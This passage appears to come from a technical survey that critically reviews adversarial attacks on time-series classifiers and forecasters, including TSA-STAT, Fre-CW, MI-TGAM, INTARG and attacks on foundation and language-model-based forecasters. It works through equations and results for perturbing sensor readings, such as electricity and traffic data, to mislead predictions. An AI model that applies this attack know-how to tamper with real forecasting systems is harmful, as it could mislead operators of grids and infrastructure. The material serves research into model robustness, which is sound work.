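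The polynomial makes this gap easy to exploit. When $a_1$ and $a_2$ are zero, the output is $a_0$ for every input, so an attacker could set $a_0$ to a real series from the target class and turn every input into that series. In z-normalised data, all series have the same mean, standard deviation and root mean square, so only the limit on skewness or kurtosis could stop this. If it didn't, the network would be right to assign the altered series to the target class, and the attack would not have found any weakness in the model.

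Nothing suggests that the published attacks did this. Belkhouja and Doppa plotted two datasets of human movement on two-dimensional maps, where the altered series stay close to their originals, usually closer than PGD examples do. But such maps can distort distances, and nobody checked the true classes of the altered series. The limits do not ensure that a series keeps its meaning, so the maps would be the only evidence that it does.

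### Does the polynomial reach further?

Belkhouja and Doppa prove a theorem that polynomials allow more adversarial examples than additive perturbations. For a single series this cannot be so in any strict sense, because every output is the input plus a change:

$$X' = X + (X' - X).$$

The proof treats the additive change as a constant, whereas the polynomial's change depends on $X$. This difference matters only when one transformation must work on several inputs. In the example with peaks of 1 and 2, the polynomial lowers the first by 0.5 and the second by 1, which adding a single vector cannot do. The theorem therefore supports the universal version of TSA-STAT but not the single-series version.

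A polynomial with different coefficients at each time step does not solve the alignment problem either, because it is as tied to its position as a fixed vector. For example, the coefficient that halves the second value does nothing to $(0,0,1)$, whose peak comes one step later. Belkhouja and Doppa do not train or test the polynomial with delays.

They compare the two approaches on WISDM using polynomials of different degrees. Degrees 1 and above fooled the networks more often than degree 0, and going beyond degree 2 brought little further gain. They describe degree 0 as the ordinary additive perturbation, but in their formula degree 0 is $a_0$ alone, which replaces the input. Adding a vector to the input requires degree 1 with $a_1$ fixed at 1. If the code follows the formula, the experiment did not include an additive attack.

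Universal and single-series attacks both produced the target class in at least 70 percent of cases in most tests on WISDM and HAPT, another dataset of human movement. Both did worse on SyntheticControl and on ChlorineConcentration, where TSA-STAT performed about as well as FGSM. Attacks built on a convolutional network also made two recurrent networks predict the target class in 37 to 89 percent of cases on eight datasets, but in less than 6 percent on the ninth, a dataset of handwritten characters.

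Belkhouja and Doppa also attacked networks trained on examples from FGSM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack. They argue that this training would have stopped TSA-STAT if the older attacks were stronger. But there is no particular reason to expect a network trained against small additive changes to resist large ones, and TSA-STAT has no limit on how far a single value may move. Its success shows that the defence does not cover this kind of change, but not which attack is stronger.

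Training on TSA-STAT examples looks more useful. It raised one network's accuracy on unaltered SyntheticControl series from 90 to 97 percent, and another's on ChlorineConcentration from 83 to 96 percent. Training on the older attacks tended to lower accuracy. Belkhouja and Doppa explain the difference as they do for DTW-AR, and the same doubts apply.

The paper also gives a certified bound, computed by adding random noise to a series and observing how the predictions change when the noise has a non-zero mean. As stated, the bound cannot be right. It guarantees the same prediction for every series whose mean is close enough to the original's, but TSA-STAT's own attacks change the prediction while keeping the mean almost constant.

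## Forecasting from overlapping windows and live data

An attack on a forecaster needs an error threshold, instead of a wrong label, to define success, much like Neekhara and colleagues' attack on speech transcripts. According to *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), researchers have studied attacks on forecasting less than attacks on classification.

Take a forecaster that reads three values and extends the straight line through the last two:

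$$\hat{x}_4 = 2x_3 - x_2.$$

A forecaster that adds the last change to the last value turns (10, 11, 12) into 13 and ignores the first value. Raising the third value by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 raises the forecast by 0.3. Halving both changes halves the effect. The forecast never switches between classes, so there is no decision boundary.

An attacker can create a decision boundary for a forecast by choosing a threshold. The boundary attack works with any yes-or-no test, such as whether the forecast has moved by more than 0.3. The shortest perturbation that reaches this threshold has an L2 length of $0.3/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.134$. A threshold of 0.6 doubles that length, so perturbation sizes from papers with different thresholds are not comparable. A yes-or-no test also discards information, because anyone who receives the forecast can see how far it moved.

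In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) call a perturbation adversarial if the error is acceptable before the attack and unacceptable after it, with a threshold for each. In their experiments they use neither threshold and instead report how much the average error rises.

Measuring the error requires the true future values, which nobody has yet. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) substitutes the model's own forecast. The attacker then tries to move the forecast away from its original value. The squared distance between a forecast and itself is zero, and so is its gradient, so FGSM would not change the series. PGD's random start avoids this, and so does aiming at a chosen target sequence. Because the true value is unknown, the attack can also make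 the forecast more accurate, for example by raising it from 13 towards a true value of 14.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack without classes

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, replace the logit margin, which a forecaster does not have, with the mean squared error between the forecast and a target sequence. This changes the role of the weight $c$. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the toy forecast by 1 and minimises

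$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c\,(2\delta_3 - \delta_2 - 1)^2.$$

The solution raises the forecast by $5c/(1+5c)$, which is 0.5 at $c = 0.2$, 0.83 at $c = 1$ and 0.98 at $c = 10$. In the toy classifier, raising $c$ above 0.2 made no difference because the image had already reached the boundary. Here a larger $c$ always brings the forecast closer to the target, but no value of $c$ makes it reach the target, so there is no smallest sufficient $c$ to search for.

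Feng and colleagues drop the search and give the forecast error a fixed weight. They clip the altered series to within 0.25 of the original, in normalised units. The clipping also replaces the box constraint, so the attack does not need a lowest and highest reading. The resulting attack is closer to PGD with a different optimiser than to a search for the smallest perturbation.

Their full method, Fre-CW, adds a loss that penalises frequency differences between the altered and original series, and between the forecast and the target. The table shows the mean absolute error between the forecast and the target for PatchTST, a transformer model, so lower values mean a stronger attack. The target was 10 percent above the true future values. ETTh1 and ETTm1 contain readings from electricity transformers.

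| Dataset | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Adapted Carlini and Wagner | Fre-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.420 | 0.359 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
| ETTm1 | 0.358 | 0.264 | 0.262 | 0.210 | 0.198 |
| Weather | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.086 |
| Electricity | 0.247 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.154 |

The adapted attack got closer to the target than PGD on all six datasets tested, both for PatchTST and for a simple linear model. The frequency loss added a small further gain. Feng and colleagues report that both of their versions also beat the older methods in untargeted attacks, but they did so on only one of the two datasets tested. On the other, ETTh1, PGD raised the error from 0.405 to 0.531, while Fre-CW raised it only to 0.498. The targets in the targeted attacks depend on the true future, so a real attacker would have to build them from the forecast.

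### One change per time step

Forecasters usually read a long series through a window that moves forward one step at a time. In a five-step series, windows of three steps cover steps 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5, so step 3 appears in all three.

Suppose an attacker wants to raise every toy forecast and may change each reading by up to 0.1. In the first window, step 3 comes last, so the attacker raises it by 0.1. In the second window, step 3 is in the middle, so the attacker lowers it by 0.1. In the third, it comes first and has no effect, so the attacker leaves it unchanged. Attacking window by window therefore gives one reading three different values, but a recorded series can hold only one of them. A universal perturbation that repeats the same vector in every window has the same problem, unless all its values are equal.

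Su and colleagues require a single change $p_t$ for each time step $t$:

$$\delta_{n,l} = p_{n+l-1} \quad \text{and} \quad |p_t| \le 0.1\,|v_t|.$$

$\delta_{n,l}$ is the change to the $l$-th reading in the window that starts at step $n$, and $v_t$ is the original reading. The second condition limits each change to 10 percent of the original reading, so a reading of zero cannot change.

How much the rule limits the attacker depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who can change each window separately can raise every toy forecast by 0.3. When overlapping windows share the same changes, each forecast rises by $2p_t - p_{t-1}$, which over a long series averages out to the mean of the changes, at most 0.1. But an attacker who accepts errors in either direction can alternate between changes of 0.1 and −0.1. The forecasts then miss by 0.3, alternately above and below, which is as large an error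 as the attacker could cause without the rule.

Su and colleagues find the shared changes by adding up the gradients from every window that contains a given time step. For step 3 of the toy series, the gradients of the three forecasts are 2, −1 and 0. They sum to 1, so the attack raises the reading. The full method, MI-TGAM, repeats this ten times with momentum.

They tested it on ETTh1, electricity consumption and road traffic, against four networks of different designs: FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer. Each network took 96 steps as input and predicted the next 96. The table shows how much each attack raised the mean squared error under the one-change rule, averaged over the four networks.

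| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | BIM with momentum | MI-TGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 6.1% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 10.9% |
| Electricity | 8.0% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| Traffic | 3.1% | 1.9% | 3.1% | 9.5% |

Much of the large lead on electricity comes from iTransformer, whose error rose by 55.6 percent. On networks the attacker had no access to, MI-TGAM raised the error by an average of 2.1 to 8.0 percent, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.6 to 4.4 percent for the best older attacks.

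Su and colleagues also ran the attacks on TimesNet and the traffic data without the rule. ADJM is an older attack designed for forecasting.

| Attack | Separate changes in each window | One change per time step |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| ADJM | 105.3% | 1.2% |
| MI-TGAM | – | 15.5% |

The drop from 85.9 to 3.8 percent overstates how much the rule weakens the attacks. To make the older attacks obey it, Su and colleagues picked one window at random for each time step and used its value, which scrambles any pattern the attack had found. Comparing 85.9 with 15.5 percent gives a better measure, though only for one network and one dataset. The iterative baselines may also have been weak. FGSM, BIM and BIM with momentum have identical results on all four traffic networks, although FGSM takes one step and the other two take ten.

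The rule applies to anyone who alters a sensor or a stored record, but not to an attacker who intercepts each request on its way to the forecaster and can send a different version of the same reading every time. Comparing two requests that share a reading would reveal the tampering.

### Readings that have not arrived

MI-TGAM follows the one-change rule, but it relies on later readings. The last window that contains a reading extends 95 steps beyond it, and the true values for that window's forecast extend another 96. To change one reading, the attack therefore uses data from up to 191 steps later, or almost eight days of hourly readings, which is available in an archive but not in a live feed.

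The Carlini and Wagner attack has the same difficulty, because it optimises the whole input at once. In a live stream, even changing only the newest reading affects later windows. Raising that reading by 0.1 raises the toy model's current forecast by 0.2, but lowers the next forecast by 0.1, when the reading moves to the middle of the window.

*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) points out that an attacker who waits sees more of the input but can change less of it. The attacker also has little time to compute the changes, and the Carlini and Wagner method took about an hour to produce one adversarial speech recording.

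Gong and colleagues trained a network to imitate a slower attack that uses the whole recording. The target model recognised ten spoken commands, each about a second long, and the attacker could add five 0.01-second bursts of noise. While the person spoke, the network kept revising its estimate of the best moments for the bursts. It changed the recognised command in up to 43.5 percent of attempts, compared with 90.5 percent for the slower attack.

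Missing information explains only part of this gap. The network's bursts were off by 0.114 seconds on average, and its estimates were still off by 0.109 seconds after it had received the whole command. Most of the timing error therefore came from imperfect imitation, and a better-trained network might do considerably better with the same input.

Other researchers have studied the limits on time and on the number of attempts. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) considers an attacker who may alter only a few items in a stream and must make a final decision about each one as it passes. *ROOM* (2022) points out that iterative attacks are too slow for real-time systems. A universal perturbation is computed in advance, but it doesn't use what the attacker observes during the attack.

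### Choosing when to act

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) attacks a forecaster that predicts the next minute's electricity use. The attacker knows the network's weights and sees a rolling buffer of recent readings, but cannot alter the network or its training data. INTARG attacks at fewer than 10 percent of time steps.

It chooses them by the width of the prediction interval, a range meant to contain the next reading with a set probability. At each step:

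1. Compute the interval for the next reading.
2. Compare its width with the widths at recent steps.
3. If it is among the widest tenth, alter the input with FGSM, BIM or a version of BIM with momentum. Otherwise leave the input alone.

Comparing each interval's width with recent widths keeps the number of attacks roughly constant when demand becomes more or less predictable. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe intervals that widen when demand is volatile, which implies that a wide interval means low confidence, though they write that it means high confidence. INTARG therefore attacks when the forecast is least certain, often around peaks in demand.

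The next table shows the root mean squared error at the attacked steps, on data scaled from 0 to 1. The baseline is an older method that does not select when to attack.

| Data | Attack | Limit | INTARG | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One household | FGSM | 0.05 | 0.253 | 0.117 |
| | FGSM | 0.15 | 0.297 | 0.237 |
| | BIM | 0.05 | 0.280 | 0.129 |
| | BIM | 0.15 | 0.310 | 0.287 |
| 25 houses in Texas | BIM | 0.05 | 0.241 | 0.100 |
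| | BIM | 0.15 | 0.289 | 0.177 |

According to the paper's abstract, INTARG increases the prediction error by up to 2.42 times, but that is relative to the baseline attack, not to an unattacked forecaster. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues give no error for the chosen steps without an attack, and those steps are hard to predict anyway. When the FGSM limit tripled on the household data, the baseline's error doubled, while INTARG's rose by only 17 percent. If the perturbations caused most of INTARG's error, it should have grown much more, so a large part of it was probably there before the attack.

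It is also unclear whether INTARG could work on a real sensor. If "leave the input alone" means that readings altered a minute earlier return to their original values, the attack breaks the one-change rule. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues do not explain what they use in place of the unknown next reading when they compute the loss gradient.

### Time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model learns from a large collection of series and then forecasts new ones without further training. Many users can share one model, so a weakness in it could affect all of them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six of these models on eight datasets, again using each model's own forecast in place of the unknown future.

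They ran PGD on the four models that provide usable gradients, and SimBA on all six, here with wave-like patterns instead of single time steps. According to Zhang and colleagues, the other two models, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, sort readings into bins, which blocks gradient attacks. The table gives the added error as a multiple of the error before the attack, from the least to the most affected dataset. A value of 1 means the error doubled.

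| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.52 to 2.50 |

TimesFM was by far the most vulnerable to PGD. Its error before the attack was similar to that of the other models, so the large multiples are not due to an unusually small starting error. PGD could also move its forecasts toward chosen targets. The attack closed 58 to 80 percent of the gap between forecast and target when the target flipped, rescaled or tilted the whole forecast, and 27 to 47 percent when the target changed only part of it.

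TimeMoE's low PGD figures are poor evidence of robustness, because SimBA, which has no access to gradients, degraded its forecasts more than PGD did on all eight datasets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model's gating mechanism, which sends inputs to different parts of the network, disrupts the gradients, as defensive distillation did. Chronos was tested only with the weaker kind of attack, so its modest losses are not strong evidence of robustness either.

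The size of the perturbations is also a concern, because it depends on the units of the data. Zhang and colleagues multiply their limit, between 0.25 and 1, by the variance of the series, which is in squared units. A series with a standard deviation of 10 kilowatts has a variance of 100, so a limit of 0.25 permits changes of 25 kilowatts, or 2.5 standard deviations. In megawatts, the same series has a variance of 0.0001, and the same limit permits changes of only 0.0025 standard deviations. Even if every series had a variance of 1, the smallest limit would be two and a half times the one Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used for classifiers. The comparison between models is still valid because all of them were tested with the same limits, but the results don't support the claim that "minimal" perturbations are enough.

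The readings closest to the forecast usually had the most influence on it, which matters especially for live data because these are the readings an attacker can still change. Zhang and colleagues also found that PGD did more damage when the models read longer histories. But they altered half of each history, so lengthening it from 128 to 512 steps also raised the number of altered readings from 64 to 256. With SegRNN, however, Su and colleagues found that longer windows made the attacks less effective.

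Liu and colleagues tested forecasters based on language models, including LLMTime, which writes a series out as text and has a model such as GPT-4 continue it. Their attack needs only to query the forecaster, and it changes readings by 2 percent of the dataset's mean. With GPT-4, the mean absolute error on Istanbul traffic data rose from 0.779 to 1.214 under the attack, and to 0.864 under random noise. The attack raised the error of iTransformer, which is not a language model, only from 0.995 to 1.034.

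They conclude that forecasters of this kind are generally less robust than smaller ones, but their results vary. TimeGPT, a large model trained only on time series, lost less accuracy than both smaller networks on the traffic data and on ETTh1. The language models tested are also several years old.

The attack itself may be weaker than it could be. It adds a small random signal $\theta$ to the series, measures how much the loss changes and computes

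$$g = \frac{L(x+\theta) - L(x)}{\theta}.$$

The numerator is a single number, so the signs in $g$ either all match those of $\theta$ or are all reversed. If the code follows the formula, the attacker learns from each query only whether to add or subtract a random pattern. Averaging over many random signals, as HopSkipJump does, should give a better direction.

Foundation models can also fail without an attacker. *TS-Fault* (2026) compared 21 forecasters on series with structural faults, such as disrupted periodicity. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai did well on clean data, where TimesFM had the second-lowest mean squared error, but had the three highest errors on the faulty series. A plausible reason is that these models rely on patterns learned from other series and cannot adjust when a fault breaks those patterns.
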